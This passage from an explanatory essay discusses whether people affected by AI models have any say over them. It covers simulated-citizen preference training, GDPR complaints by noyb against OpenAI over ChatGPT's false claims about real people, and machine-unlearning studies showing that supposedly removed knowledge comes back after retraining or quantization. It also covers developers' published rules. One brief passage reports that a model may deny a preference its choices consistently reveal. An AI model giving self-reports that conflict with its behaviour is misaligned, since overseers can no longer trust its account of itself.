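Mazeika and colleagues tried a version without human participants. They had a language model play six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes from US census data, and trained a small model to match the citizens' votes. The small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen. This shows that developers can change a model's measured preferences quite easily. But the method gives real citizens no influence, since simulated citizens can't object to what the simulation gets wrong.

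### Data-protection rights in Europe

European law comes closer to giving people a say over what others have taught a system about them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected, and in some circumstances have data erased. They can also object to certain uses, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, these rights apply to data about a person regardless of who supplied it.

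An opinion can count as personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on the exam script of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, were data about Nowak as well as about the examiner. By the same reasoning, a stored remark that Roose is a menace would be data about Roose. The right to object would suit him better than the right to correct inaccuracies, because "I hate Kevin Roose" isn't a factual claim about him. It isn't clear how these rights apply to an attitude spread over billions of numerical settings inside a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data still contains any.

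The complaints against OpenAI have concerned falsehoods. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed the first in April 2024 over ChatGPT's mistakes about real people (Fortune, 2024). That complaint arose from a wrong date of birth. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI answered that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

Blocking a person's name is a crude way to stop a model from making false claims about them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block stops that claim, but it also stops ChatGPT from saying that Hood helped expose the bribery, and from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

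The second complaint, Holmen's, came in March 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI had by then updated its model so it no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the training data. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

Neither complaint has been answered quickly. The Austrian authority decided that it wasn't solely responsible for judging the first, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still showed it as pending more than eighteen months after filing. Ireland has also taken the lead on Holmen's case, which noyb lists as pending after more than eighteen months. noyb's log for that case has no entry since June 2025.

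A person doesn't have to fight such a case alone. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* reports on a July 2026 decision about a cookie banner on a Belgian broadcaster's website. The Belgian regulator had dismissed the complaint because noyb, rather than the individual it represented, was clearly driving it. The European Data Protection Board overturned the dismissal, which should make it easier for organisations to bring complaints for people who lack the time or money.

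### Making a model forget

If Holmen wins, OpenAI may have to remove something from a trained model. The cleanest way would be to retrain the model without the offending text, but that is far too expensive to do for each request. Machine unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. One simple version reverses the usual training step, which makes the unwanted text less probable.

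Tests suggest that these methods often hide information without removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that storing a model's numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, can also undo unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this change and 83% after it.

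These experiments measured the removal of facts, and an attitude might be harder to remove. Roose would presumably like models to keep the facts about his career and lose the hostility, but both come partly from the same articles. Being forgotten altogether would be a serious loss for a journalist, and it might not last, since a chatbot that can search the web may find the articles again.

Unlearning is useful mainly for carrying out a decision about what to remove from a model. If Dave had a legal right to have what his neighbours said about him removed, unlearning might one day make that possible. Without such a right, the developer decides what to remove.

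### Rules that developers publish

Developers also write down how their models should treat people outside the conversation. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should act on from everyone else, and asks Claude to care about the well-being of both. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh privacy, welfare and autonomy, and to consider whether the people facing a risk have consented to it. If someone wants to do something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should usually respect their choice.

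The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. They also limit models to goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself. A model that followed this rule would never adopt a goal about Dave just because many people in its training data wanted him to change.

Such rules can protect Dave without giving him any influence, much as a law against assault protects a tourist who can't vote. That protection may be enough for many purposes. But the company can rewrite the rules without asking Dave, and he can't enforce them, so they don't give him the say that SPADI requires.

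A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model asked directly whether it values one country's people above another's may answer no, even though its choices show a consistent preference.

Anthropic's question about consent comes closest to giving Dave a say, but Claude usually has to answer it for him. If a neighbour wants help with a campaign to make Dave give up his habit, Claude has to guess from the neighbour's description what Dave would agree to. Dave isn't part of the conversation and will probably never find out about it.
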